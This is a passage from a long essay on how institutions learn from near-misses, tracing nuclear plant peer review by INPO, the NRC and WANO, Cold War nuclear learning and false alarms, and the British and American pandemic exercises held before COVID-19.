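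Rees also considered the NRC important, because utilities listened to INPO partly to avoid action by a regulator that could shut down their plants, as it did at Peach Bottom. The two bodies have an agreement to share operating data, and if INPO learns of a breach that the law requires a utility to report, it has to make sure the NRC is told. An equivalent of INPO for AI companies would also need the backing of a body with similar power.

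### Measuring how close an event came

A stuck valve at 9% power doesn't show how bad the same fault would be at 100%. Staff in the NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme pick out event reports and inspection findings that look dangerous, and run each through a computer model of the plant to estimate the probability of severe core damage. The threshold for a precursor is one in a million, and a precursor is "significant" if the probability was at least one in a thousand.

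In a simplified example with invented figures, a storm cuts a plant off from the electricity grid while one of its two emergency diesel generators is broken. Core damage would then require three more failures: the second generator doesn't start (1 in 20), a steam-driven cooling pump fails (1 in 10), and nobody restores power in time (1 in 10). Multiplying these gives a probability of 1 in 2,000, which is well above the threshold for a precursor but below the threshold for a significant one. If both generators had been in working order and failed independently, the probability would have been 1 in 40,000.

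The broken generator adds to the risk even if there is no storm. Suppose it is out of service for 73 days, a fifth of a year, at a plant that loses its grid connection once in 50 years on average. The chance of losing the grid in that time is 1 in 250. Multiplying this by the extra chance of core damage if the grid is lost without that generator adds about two in a million to the probability of core damage, which is just enough to be recorded. The NRC's actual models include many such sequences at once.

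These scores let the NRC compare a loose valve with a hurricane, and identify a frightening event that did no harm. But they depend on the model, which may omit a common cause that would disable both generators. The programme partly checks for such gaps, because engineers learn what to add when an event unfolds in a way the model left out.

The NRC found 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, or about one per reactor every 13 years. This was the lowest total for any ten years since the programme began. But 16 precursors in the last three years involved emergency diesel generators, which equals the highest number on record.

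### Did peer review make the plants safer?

INPO reported that in the early 1980s a typical American plant had a capacity factor of 63%, meaning it produced 63% of the electricity it would have produced by running at full power all year. It also had about six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median capacity factor was above 91%, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns at all. Workers' radiation doses and industrial accidents had both fallen to about a seventh of their earlier level. At the end of 2024 the industry was still doing about as well, though emergency shutdowns had risen for a while in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record-low years.

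Serious events also became rare. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance* (2022) reports an average of almost zero significant reactor events a year for more than 25 years.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to INPO, because every operator joined at the start and there are no non-members to compare them with. In 1998, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effect and credited it with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output, but any such model depends on assumptions about how the plants would have performed without INPO.

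The NRC explains the improvement by the changes it made itself after Three Mile Island. It stationed at least two inspectors at each plant, required immediate notice of serious events, expanded emergency planning and paid more attention to human error. These changes came in the same years as INPO's reviews and often dealt with the same problems. Experience must also have helped, since many of the plants were new in 1980 and crews learn how their own machinery behaves whether or not anyone inspects them.

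Market reform is another possible explanation for the improvement in safety. From 1999 onwards, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that had to compete on price, and some people feared that the new owners would cut corners. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman compared the reactors that were sold with those that weren't. She found that safety did not get worse after the sales and improved on some measures. INPO membership cannot explain that difference, since both groups belonged. But the sales cannot explain the main improvement, because significant events had already fallen close to zero before 1999.

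Profit may also explain part of INPO's success. According to one of its executives, even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so advice that prevents shutdowns pays for itself. But safety and profit sometimes conflict. Some dangers can be found only by shutting down the reactor for an inspection, and a plant that postpones the inspection will have a high capacity factor as long as no undetected problem forces it to shut down.

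### Davis-Besse again

Davis-Besse was such a plant. In 2001 staff at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to check theirs, and its staff prepared an order to shut Davis-Besse down by the end of the year. According to *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision*, a report by critics of the agency, the staff then compromised with the owner and let the reactor run until 16 February 2002.

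When workers finally examined the lid, they found that boric acid from the leaking cooling water had eaten a hole the size of a football through about six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining was still holding back the water. The NRC later estimated that the corrosion, together with weaknesses in the plant's emergency cooling, had added about 6 in 1,000 to the probability of core damage over a year, six times the threshold for a significant precursor.

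INPO had been inspecting the plant for two decades, and the acid had been corroding it for several years. INPO's visits were meant to catch management that lets a leak go on that long. In its analysis, INPO blamed shortcomings in the plant's safety culture and called the event a defining moment for the industry.

Still, the lesson spread much better than it had in 1977, when other operators heard nothing for 18 months after the earlier event at Davis-Besse. The discovery at Oconee led people to look under the acid at Davis-Besse, though later than they should have. INPO sent its recommendations to the whole industry before the end of 2002, and in 2003 it also began sending specialists to look for similar leaks. By 2007 every American plant had carried out the recommendations, and INPO's teams had reviewed the results.

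### WANO and the flood at Fukushima

Operators around the world set up the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), their version of INPO, in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster, and it began peer reviews in 1991. *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process* (Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen, 2003) describes a gentler arrangement than the American one. WANO reviewed plants at their request, kept everything in the reviews confidential, and regarded the station manager as the customer. By early 2000, half of the world's nuclear plants had hosted a review.

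The reviewers looked for departures from plant or industry standards, and relied on their own experience to decide what mattered. This is a good way to find a plant that has fallen behind the others. It is much less likely to expose a danger that the whole industry underestimates, because the reviewers underestimate it too.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the grid. Its emergency generators started, but within an hour a tsunami had flooded most of them, along with the electrical equipment that distributed their power. Three reactors melted down. The plant had plenty of backup generators, but one wave could reach nearly all of them, which made this a common-cause failure.

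Floods at other plants had already shown the danger. In December 1999 a storm sent water over the defences of the Blayais plant in France and knocked out some of its safety pumps. In 2004 the Indian Ocean tsunami flooded pumps at a nuclear plant near Madras. TEPCO, the owner of Fukushima, had a 2008 calculation in which a tsunami of more than 15 metres reached the site, well over twice the height planned for at the plant. TEPCO asked for more research and left the defences as they were.

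Before the Fukushima accident, WANO's reviews dealt mainly with how people operated a plant, and left its design to the owner and the national regulator. A team could have spent weeks at Fukushima and found the crew competent without asking how high the sea might rise. WANO extended its reviews to some aspects of design and to the handling of severe accidents, and made them more frequent, only after the accident.

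### The price of secrecy

INPO and WANO both keep their findings on individual plants from the public. INPO's members may not pass its reports to outsiders and try to keep them out of lawsuits. This confidentiality is meant to encourage candour, as in aviation's confidential reporting. Wahlström and colleagues thought that publicity made reviews by the International Atomic Energy Agency, a United Nations body, less candid. The results of those reviews often became public, and the reports tended to be diplomatic.

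Publicity doesn't always have that effect. In the 1990s Ontario Hydro, a Canadian utility, closed several of its nuclear plants for long periods because of a review, and it put the full text of the review online. A company that already knows it is in trouble may want a harsh public review to justify drastic repairs.

Secrecy also makes INPO hard to evaluate. Outsiders can't check whether its low scores went to the plants that later had trouble, or what score Davis-Besse had while its reactor lid was corroding. Most of the evidence for INPO's success comes from INPO. Its members do see the lessons, but foreign operators now see fewer of them because American export controls have restricted what INPO can send to WANO.

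### The companies outside

INPO membership has always been voluntary, which mattered little while everyone joined. By April 2026, dozens of new companies wanted to build reactors in the United States, and many had never built one. Nine were in a Department of Energy pilot programme that aimed to have reactors running by 4 July. Camacho reported that only one of the nine, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join within the year. An adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, thought it was too early to commit to a system designed for much larger plants.

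Timing explains some of this, since a company that has only designs has no operations to review. INPO had 11 reactor vendors in its supplier programme and was talking to a dozen more. But Rees's explanation also fits newcomers less well. An established utility has billions of dollars in working reactors that another company's accident could make worthless, while a start-up has much less to lose and may run out of money before its safety record matters. A start-up can also benefit from the industry's good name without helping to maintain it.

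The NRC, meanwhile, was planning to inspect plants less often. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, defended the change by citing the industry's strong safety culture, and said INPO's reviews were far more intrusive than the agency's own. He may well be right about the companies that belong to INPO. But they have been willing to accept such reviews partly because of the NRC, and it was the NRC that closed the Peach Bottom plant.

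## What states learned about nuclear war without fighting one

Reactor operators changed their practices after Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Nuclear war planners have no such disaster to study, because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki in August 1945. In the early 1960s Alain Enthoven, a civilian analyst at the Pentagon, told an officer who disagreed with him about war plans, "General, I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." In *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?*, Nye (2011) quotes the remark to explain how strategists built elaborate theories on very little evidence.

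The United States and the Soviet Union changed how they handled nuclear weapons. They set up a direct line between their capitals and stopped testing bombs in the atmosphere, and American engineers fitted warheads with better safety devices. It is harder to establish whether they made these changes because they had learned something, and whether what they learned was true.

### Learning and mere change

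*Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (1987), by the political scientist Joseph Nye, is the best-known attempt to explain what states learned about nuclear war without fighting one. It distinguishes simple learning, in which a government finds better means to the same ends, from complex learning, in which it also reconsiders the ends. An air force that spreads out its bombers after a study of surprise attack is an example of simple learning. Learning is complex when, for example, a government decides that avoiding nuclear war matters more than winning one.

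Nye looked for learning in five areas and found different amounts in each. His 2011 article describes shared conclusions in four of them and leaves out the fifth, the structure of each side's deterrent forces.

| Area | What both sides came to believe | What they did together |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive power | Nuclear war would be ruinous | Avoided fighting each other directly; declared in 1985 that nobody could win a nuclear war |
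| Control of weapons | Accidents, false alarms and escalation were real dangers | Hotline in 1963; talks on accidents and on incidents at sea in the early 1970s |
| Spread of weapons | Nuclear exports would not stay peaceful | Cooperated from the mid-1960s |
| Arms race | It was costly and unstable | Arms control agreements in the 1970s |

The American and Soviet governments at first learned separately, and more than two decades passed before their common views led to formal cooperation. Both learned from tests and calculations how destructive hydrogen bombs were. Nikita Khrushchev recalled that when he became Soviet leader and learned the facts, he could not sleep for several days, until he convinced himself that nobody could ever use the weapons. Learning from tests is the best case in the nuclear record of learning before a catastrophe. A bomb releases the same energy on a test range as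 it would over a city, so tests could show how destructive the weapons would be in war, though not how frightened leaders would behave.

Some people in each government drew other conclusions. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, who ran the Strategic Air Command, told a government adviser that if he saw Soviet aircraft gathering for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. When the adviser objected that this was not national policy, LeMay replied that it was his policy. In the Soviet Union in 1965, one general called it a dangerous illusion to think that nuclear war could still serve political ends, while a lieutenant colonel warned that ruling out victory would demoralise the army.

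Levy (1994), in *Learning and foreign policy*, a review of research on the subject, explains why a new policy is poor evidence of learning. Levy defines learning as a change in what people believe, or in how sure they are of it, that results from interpreting experience. Bar-Siman-Tov, in *Adaptation and Learning in Conflict Management, Reduction, and Resolution*, sets out the four stages by which Levy thinks learning can change a policy. Leaders change their beliefs, conclude that the policy no longer serves their aims, and overcome the obstacles to changing it, and institutions mobilise enough political support to carry the change through.

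A policy can also change without anyone having learned anything. A new leader may arrive with different beliefs, the balance of power may shift, or officials may cite history to justify something they already wanted. Leaders can also learn something and leave the policy as it was. Levy cites research suggesting that Yuri Andropov, who led the Soviet Union from 1982 to 1984, had concluded that Soviet troops should leave Afghanistan but thought withdrawal politically impossible. To show that a government learned from an event, a historian therefore needs evidence that people changed their minds because of it and that their new beliefs influenced the policy. Levy also counts it as learning when people draw false conclusions.

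### Cuba

In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy blockaded the island, and Khrushchev eventually withdrew the missiles. Nye (2023) reports in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* that Kennedy put the chance of war at between one in three and one in two, though he did not necessarily mean unlimited nuclear war.

Cooperation followed quickly. In June 1963 Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech at American University in Washington, and ten days later the two governments agreed to set up the hotline. In August they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

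The hotline has the clearest link to the crisis. Khrushchev's long letter of 26 October took about twelve hours to reach Washington in full, and two days later he had his acceptance of a settlement read out on Moscow radio to save time. But the United States had already proposed better emergency communications in April 1962, and negotiators had been working on a test ban since 1958, largely because people feared radioactive fallout. The crisis seems to have turned existing proposals into agreements, though the Soviet decision to agree may also have had other causes. *Back from the Brink* (Weil 2011) tests learning against several of these, including the balance of nuclear forces and Khrushchev's quarrel with China.

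Kennedy also went into the crisis with lessons from other people's failures. One came from the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France gave in to Hitler. Levy notes that Kennedy invoked it over Cuba, as Anthony Eden had done over Suez and Harry Truman over Korea. Kennedy had also recently read *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's history of how Europe's governments stumbled into the First World War. He could not tell from these precedents whether he should stand firm to avoid another Munich or be cautious to avoid another 1914.

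The public drew a partly wrong lesson from the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy had privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, and both governments kept this secret for years. Anyone who knew only the official story had good reason to conclude that firmness alone had worked.

For about thirty years, the people best placed to learn from the Cuban missile crisis underestimated how close it had come to nuclear war. In 1987, veterans of both governments met at Harvard to go over the crisis. Fyodor Burlatsky, a former adviser to Khrushchev, recalled in the interview *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* (1987, American Archive of Public Broadcasting) that everyone there concluded there had been no nuclear warheads in Cuba. In fact, the Soviet Union had sent warheads, including some for short-range weapons that its troops could have used against an American invasion. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's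 defence secretary, learned this only in the 1990s and said that the world had come "within a hair breadth of nuclear war" (quoted in Toton and Scouras, 2019).

### Bombs that fell by accident

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One bomb's parachute opened, and as the bomb fell it went through most of the steps that would have armed it in an attack. When it hit the ground, it generated a firing signal. A single switch, still set to "safe", kept the signal from setting off the bomb.

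Popular accounts soon held that five of the bomb's six safety devices had failed. Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for much of the weapon's engineering, corrected this in a 1969 memorandum. The bomb had four such devices, and three had not prevented it from arming. He concluded that the design was not safe enough for bombers that stayed in the air on alert. The memorandum remained secret until 2013.

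Two later accidents were harder to hide. In January 1966 a B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares in Spain. The conventional explosives in two of its four hydrogen bombs went off on impact with the ground and scattered plutonium over farmland. The US Navy spent about eighty days recovering another bomb from the sea. In January 1968 a bomber crashed near the Thule air base in Greenland and contaminated the ice.

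The United States ended its routine flights of nuclear-armed bombers within days of the Thule crash. The accident clearly determined the timing, but McNamara had been trying to end the flights since 1966 because they were expensive and missiles had made them less necessary.

In March 1968 the Pentagon required that the chance of a new weapon exploding by accident be no more than one in a billion over its life in normal conditions, and no more than one in a million in an accident such as a fire or a crash. To meet these limits, Sandia developed a new arrangement of switches. A "strong link" blocks electricity from the detonators unless it receives a pattern of signals that a fire or a short circuit is very unlikely to produce. A "weak link" is a part the bomb can't detonate without. Engineers design it to fail in heat before the strong link does, so a fire hot enough to destroy the strong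 link should already have disabled the bomb.

The new system was carefully designed to guard against common-cause failure, and the accidents probably helped prompt it. But the first bomb with the system entered service in 1977, sixteen years after the Goldsboro accident. In 1990, a congressional panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell found that only about half of American warheads had it.

The coded locks that now prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons address a different danger from the one at Goldsboro, and their history starts earlier, though people sometimes also credit Goldsboro with them. Members of Congress who toured NATO bases in late 1960 were alarmed to find American bombs on allied aircraft with little more than a sentry to guard them.

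### War games

From the 1950s, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that worked for the Air Force, had people act out international crises. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a study of those early games, notes that many people at RAND had fled or lived through the Second World War, and few were cavalier about nuclear war. A Macmillan extract on crisis games describes the usual rules. Each team does what it thinks its real counterpart would do, an umpire forbids impossible moves, and nobody has perfect intelligence about the other side.

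Proud Prophet, a secret Pentagon game held in June 1983, is the one most often credited with changing policy. Its players used actual war plans, and Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger and the country's most senior military officer took part. According to *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012), by the strategist Paul Bracken, the American side fired a few nuclear weapons to persuade Moscow to stop. The team playing the Soviet Union treated this as an attack on the homeland and responded with a huge salvo. The simulated death toll reached half a billion. Bracken credits the game with ending loose official talk about limited nuclear war.

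The dates cast doubt on the claim that Proud Prophet changed national policy. In April 1982, more than a year before the game, President Ronald Reagan told the public that nobody could win a nuclear war. In October 1983 he watched *The Day After*, a television film about the destruction of a Kansas town, and wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed. Over the following months he received reports that Soviet leaders feared an American attack. Any of these might explain his softer tone in January 1984. American war plans also kept their limited nuclear options. The game may well have frightened Weinberger, but the evidence that it changed policy is mainly Bracken's account.

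War games can supply evidence even if they change nobody's mind. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly, 2018) examines declassified records of Cold War games in which senior American officials faced a possible nuclear war. Surveys had raised doubts about whether the American public objects to using nuclear weapons, but the public would not make the decision. Pauly therefore studied whether the players were willing to use the weapons in different scenarios, and why.

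The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons partly because they feared retaliation, as deterrence theory would predict, but also because they worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better. One might expect people to be more reckless in a game, where nobody can die, than in a real crisis, so the players' restraint is some evidence that leaders would also hold back in a real one.

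A crisis simulation still may not predict what a president would do. A player who launches has to explain it to colleagues the same afternoon, which encourages caution. A real leader might have slept badly for a week, have minutes to decide, and believe that waiting would mean losing the country's own missiles. Most participants were advisers standing in for the people who would decide. Organisers also seldom ran the same scenario twice, so it is hard to tell a general tendency from one group's mood. Anderson (2022), in *The Value of Nuclear Crisis Simulations*, calls for more senior civilians to play, which would at least give future decision-makers some practice.

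Realistic exercises can also be dangerous. Blackwell's *Cognitive Hyper-Dissonance* found that when governments used military exercises as nuclear signals, the other side rarely received the intended message. In November 1983, NATO's Able Archer 83 exercise rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, and Soviet forces responded by putting some nuclear-capable aircraft on higher alert. Historians still disagree about how close this came to war. Maloney's *Dangerously Straining the System* (2015) cites a 2005 interview in which a former Soviet commander said that the plan was to strike first once tensions began to rise in a crisis. If he was right, an opponent that planned to strike first might have mistaken NATO's exercise for a real attack.

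### Sagan's test of two theories

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used the records of American nuclear forces to test two theories about dangerous technology. One of them, high-reliability theory, came largely from researchers at Berkeley who had studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and power grids. They thought an organisation could run a hazardous system with very few serious failures if its leaders put safety first and it had backups, trained people well enough to trust their judgement on the spot, and learned from trial, error and simulation.

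The sociologist Charles Perrow had argued the opposite in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He thought that in some systems, parts interact in ways nobody can foresee, and one failure leads to the next too fast for anyone to intervene. Such systems will eventually have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them, and extra safeguards can increase the danger by adding complexity.

Sagan found a long series of dangerous incidents in nuclear command, many previously unknown, and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better than high-reliability theory did. Nuclear command had looked like a favourable case for high-reliability theory because it had strict discipline, generous budgets, many backups and no accidental war.

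One of his most telling examples is Thule, a base with a radar that watched for Soviet missiles. From 1961, as a safeguard, the Strategic Air Command kept a nuclear-armed B-52 flying nearby so that its crew could report whether the base was still there if communications failed. But if the bomber had crashed on the base and one of its bombs had exploded, the radar, its communications and the airborne observer would all have gone silent at once, just as they would in a Soviet attack. The bomber that crashed in January 1968 was on this mission and came down about seven miles from the base.

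False alarms in the warning systems also tested whether organisations had learned.

| Date | Apparent attack | Cause | Why people rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 1962 | A missile from Cuba heading for Florida | Radar operators were running a test tape when a satellite came into view | Nothing exploded at the predicted time |
| 9 November 1979 | A massive Soviet missile strike | Training data reached the live warning displays | Satellites and radars detected no missiles |
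| 3 and 6 June 1980 | Missile numbers that kept changing | A computer chip failed | The displays disagreed, and sensors detected nothing |
| 26 September 1983 | Five American missiles heading for the Soviet Union | Sunlight on clouds misled Soviet satellites | The duty officer doubted that an attack would be so small |

In 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, test material got mixed up with real warnings and made it look as though an attack had begun. Something very similar happened in 1979. The North American air defence command did learn from these false alarms, but it moved its testing to a separate site only after the second.

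Sagan thought secrecy and blame explained much of this slowness. Units had reasons to hide mistakes from superiors, commanders had reasons to blame individual operators, and classification kept outsiders from checking either account. Levy cites a similar explanation for why the US government failed to learn from its botched invasion of Cuba in 1961, when subordinates who told the truth took a personal risk.

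The Soviet false alarm of 1983 shows the effect of such incentives. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the alarm as a malfunction before he could be sure it was one. His superiors first praised him, then reprimanded him for failing to keep his log. Petrov later said that rewarding him would have embarrassed the people who had built the system. The public did not learn of the incident until the 1990s. He then became famous as the man who saved the world, which overstates his part, because he could not order a launch and other officers would have looked for confirmation from ground radar. Passing a false report of an attack up the chain at such a tense time would still have been dangerous.

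Defenders of high-reliability theory can instead read the same alarms as evidence that backups work. In 1979 independent sensors contradicted the displays, and officers dismissed the warning within minutes. The Berkeley researchers also replied that they had described how a few organisations managed to be very safe, and had never promised that every organisation could. Their reply is fair, but it does not answer Sagan's evidence about hidden and distorted reports, and an organisation cannot learn by trial and error if its members conceal the errors.

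### Luck mistaken for control

McNamara came to believe that both sides had "lucked out" in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Hatfield's *Luck in war* contrasts this with the view of Donald Rumsfeld, a later defence secretary, who credited the West's success in the Cold War to courage and resolve. If skill kept the peace in 1962, leaders can reasonably run such risks again, but if luck did, they should avoid crises altogether.

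Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist at Sciences Po in Paris, thinks governments too often mistake luck for skill. *The unbearable lightness of luck* reviews the research on how far anyone can predict or control a nuclear crisis, identifies three failures to learn from past crises, and warns that overconfidence is dangerous. It finds that some sources of overconfidence are particularly acute in France. *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (Pelopidas, 2020) adds that military and political leaders have long acknowledged the role of luck in nuclear crises, but scholars have not accounted for it.

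He uses "luck" to mean, roughly, that something other than the controls prevented an explosion. The distinction between luck and control is useful but not always easy to apply. At Goldsboro a safety switch worked, so the outcome could be credited to control. But Jones regarded it as a narrow escape, because he knew how easily a stray current might have bypassed the switch as the aircraft broke up.

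### What 81 years without nuclear war can prove

The absence of nuclear war in the 81 years from 1945 to 2026 does not settle the matter, because it is consistent with an annual risk of 1% or even 2%. If the risk were 1% every year, the chance of avoiding war for all 81 years would be 0.99⁸¹, or about 44%. At 2% a year, it would be about 19%. A constant risk of 5% looks unlikely, since the chance would then be less than 2%.

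Nye objects to such calculations because they treat each year's risk as independent. He argues that war was less likely in 1963 because it had been so likely in 1962, when the crisis taught or terrified the leaders. The objection is reasonable, and it matters a great deal for estimates of future risk. If the annual risk began at 1% and halved every year, the chance of a nuclear war ever happening would be less than 2%.

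The record cannot show that this is what happened, however. The table compares several invented histories.

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 81 years without one | Risk next year |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1% | 92% | 0.1% |
| Always 0.75% | 54% | 0.75% |
| Always 1% | 44% | 1% |
| Always 2% | 19% | 2% |
| 3% for the first 18 years, then 0.1% | 54% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% for the first 63 years, then 3% | 54% | 3% |
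| One in three in 1962, otherwise 0.1% | 62% | 0.1% |

Suppose that states learned from the Cuban missile crisis and cut the yearly risk of nuclear war from 3% to 0.1%. Their chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war would have been 54%. It would have been the same if they had learned nothing and the risk had stayed at 0.75% throughout. It would also have been the same if the risk had been 0.1% for the first 63 years and then risen to 3%, because the order of the safe and dangerous years does not affect the overall chance. Someone who knows only that no war occurred therefore cannot tell which of these three histories is true, although the risk for the coming year is thirty times higher in the third than in the first.

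Evidence about individual crises and false alarms might help estimate the risk of nuclear war. Hellman, a critic of American nuclear strategy, has proposed analysing deterrence with the kind of probability model that engineers use for reactors. Toton and Scouras suggest starting with the close calls of the Cuban crisis as a practical test. Hellman concedes that crises are harder to model because they vary continuously in severity, whereas a cooling pump either works or doesn't. Engineers can also run a pump thousands of times to see how often it fails. Kennedy's estimate that the chance of war was between one in three and one in two was a judgement about a single event, and historians have only that event to check it against.

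## Pandemic exercises before COVID-19

Unlike nuclear war games, pandemic exercises could be checked against a real event. Britain rehearsed an influenza pandemic in October 2016 and the United States did so in August 2019, and by early 2020 both governments faced a real pandemic. In both countries, participants had correctly identified weaknesses that soon did serious harm, and many of those weaknesses remained when COVID-19 arrived.

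### Exercise Cygnus

More than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus from 18 to 20 October 2016. They came from 13 government departments, the health service, the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, six prisons and eight local resilience forums (partnerships of local public services that plan for emergencies). Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020), the official report on the exercise, describes a scenario in which an influenza pandemic affected up to half the population and could cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The exercise began in the scenario's seventh week, when the government had ordered a vaccine but did not yet have it.

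Participants worked from their usual offices where possible and communicated by telephone and email. Ministers and officials held four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee.

Public Health England, the agency that ran the exercise, thought the command structure was sound but found the country's plans, policies and capability "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". No document gave an overview of the whole response. Some plans referred to organisations that no longer existed, and some organisations had no written plan and relied on staff who remembered the 2009 swine flu pandemic. The health service intended to free hospital beds by moving patients into social care, but local officials doubted that care providers could take them.

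The agency drew 22 lessons, and the government accepted them all. In October 2020 the government told Parliament that it had acted on each one, according to Parallel Parliament (2020). An internal government table from earlier that year, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) published, lists eight lessons as fully addressed, six as partly addressed and eight as still in progress. Both statements can be true, because starting work on a lesson counts as acting on it.

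| Problem found in 2016 | Position in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Laws too rigid for a severe pandemic | Draft bill ready; it became the basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020 |
| No overall plan of who does what | Officials paused the work to plan for leaving the EU without a deal |
| Too little spare capacity in social care | Policy paper finished; work on guidance paused |
| Too little capacity to manage extra deaths | Framework still in draft; officials warned in November 2019 that some areas fell far short |
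| Unclear effects of closing schools | Legal power to close them drafted; study of the effects unfinished |
| No settled approach to hospital triage | Marked complete, on the strength of unpublished briefing papers |

The action in the last row was labelled "complete" even though officials had approved only an approach to triage and the health service was still writing the guidance that hospitals would use. The draft bill was a clearer success because it saved time when the government needed emergency powers quickly. The prison service also reported using its post-Cygnus planning early in the COVID-19 response.

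### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran Crimson Contagion as a series in 2019. It held two tabletop exercises and a seminar, then the main exercise from 13 to 16 August. Participants in the main exercise came from 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 15 tribal nations and pueblos, 74 local health bodies, 87 hospitals and more than 100 private organisations. The White House National Security Council also took part.

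In the scenario, tourists caught a new influenza virus in China and flew home with it. The exercise began 47 days after the first American case, with forecasts of 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths in the United States.

HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes serious gaps in authority, money and supplies. HHS was supposed to lead the response but had no power to assign tasks to other departments and no money to pay for their help. It expected to need more than $10 billion at once for vaccines and other supplies. The law that releases federal disaster funds did not clearly cover a pandemic. American factories could not make enough masks, needles or vaccine, and HHS expected other countries to keep their own stocks.

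Coordination also failed in many smaller ways. States did not know which agency to ask for supplies, and some resent requests because nobody had acknowledged them. HHS and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used incompatible computer systems, so staff copied information between them by hand. The two agencies sent the White House separate briefings that did not fully agree.

The report lists 33 findings, some of them strengths, and a list that long was likely to include a few that came true. But its opening summary was about authority, money and supplies, and all three caused trouble within months. Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Historically Unprepared* (2022), an investigation by the committee's majority staff, describes what happened:

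- **Money.** HHS's two emergency funds were nearly empty in January 2020, and one had received no new money since 1999. The White House did not ask Congress for more until 24 February.
- **Supplies.** The government signed its first large contracts for protective equipment on 21 March, and deliveries under them began in May. In March, New Jersey received less than 5% of the N95 respirators it had requested, while North Dakota received more than 73,000 without asking for any.
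- **Leadership.** The vice president took over the response from HHS in late February, and FEMA became the lead agency on 19 March.

HHS had little time to carry out the report's recommendations. It dated the report January 2020, the month the United States confirmed its first case of COVID-19. Several officials told the Senate committee that the findings had come too late to use. Rick Bright, who ran the HHS office that develops vaccines and treatments for emergencies, disagreed, saying that drafts had circulated earlier and that many people had ignored or failed to apply them.

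Both accounts are probably right about different findings. Five months was too short to build mask factories, but long enough to agree on a form for requesting supplies. The larger gaps were already known. A 2018 exercise for senior officials had anticipated a severe shortage of respirators and masks, and a review of 36 reports on exercises and emergencies between 2004 and 2016 had recommended arranging pandemic funding in advance. FEMA staff had proposed including a pandemic in the 2018 national exercise, but hurricanes took priority.

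### The wrong scenario

Cygnus and Crimson Contagion both simulated an influenza pandemic, not a coronavirus one. Influenza was at the top of Britain's official list of risks, and American planners had similar priorities. Of the 15 pandemic exercises that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) held between 2010 and 2019, 13 were about influenza.

The starting point of the two exercises may have mattered as much as the choice of virus. Both began with the disease already spreading widely, so nobody practised finding or containing the first cases. Counting from the first confirmed American case of COVID-19, day 47 was 8 March 2020. By then the CDC's first test kits had failed, and it had tested fewer than 1,200 people by the end of February. In Britain, no exercise before 2020 had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's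 *Module 1 report* (July 2024).

British officials had rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak, though on a small scale. In February 2016, eight months before Cygnus, they held Exercise Alice, which simulated an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a disease far deadlier than most influenza. The scenario began with three patients and grew to 50 cases with 650 contacts. Participants discussed South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people during a MERS outbreak the year before. They agreed on 12 actions, including a briefing paper on the South Korean response and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation.

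The Department of Health never assigned the actions to anyone. Officials partly completed some of them, but did not write the paper on South Korea or plan for quarantine. Rehearsing the right kind of virus was therefore not enough, although a larger exercise might have been harder to ignore. The Inquiry also found that nobody in the department or at Public Health England had combined the results of Alice and Cygnus and asked how Britain might slow a new disease that could cause a pandemic.

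Ministers briefly looked beyond the Cygnus scenario. In February 2017, a cabinet subcommittee chaired by the prime minister, Theresa May, agreed that officials should plan for different kinds of pandemic, consider "more radical measures" to control transmission, and consider encouraging people outside essential services to stay at home. The work plan that officials drew up two months later left out all three.

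### Known gaps that stayed open

Officials had known about the problem in social care for years, so a different scenario would not have revealed much more about it. After Britain's first case of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) in 2003, participants in Exercise Shipshape pointed out the need for a care homes strategy, along with contact tracing, quarantine, protective equipment and spare hospital capacity. In 2014, the most significant failing identified in a Welsh exercise was the capacity of adult social care. Cygnus participants raised the problem again in 2016, and it was still unsolved when COVID-19 reached care homes.

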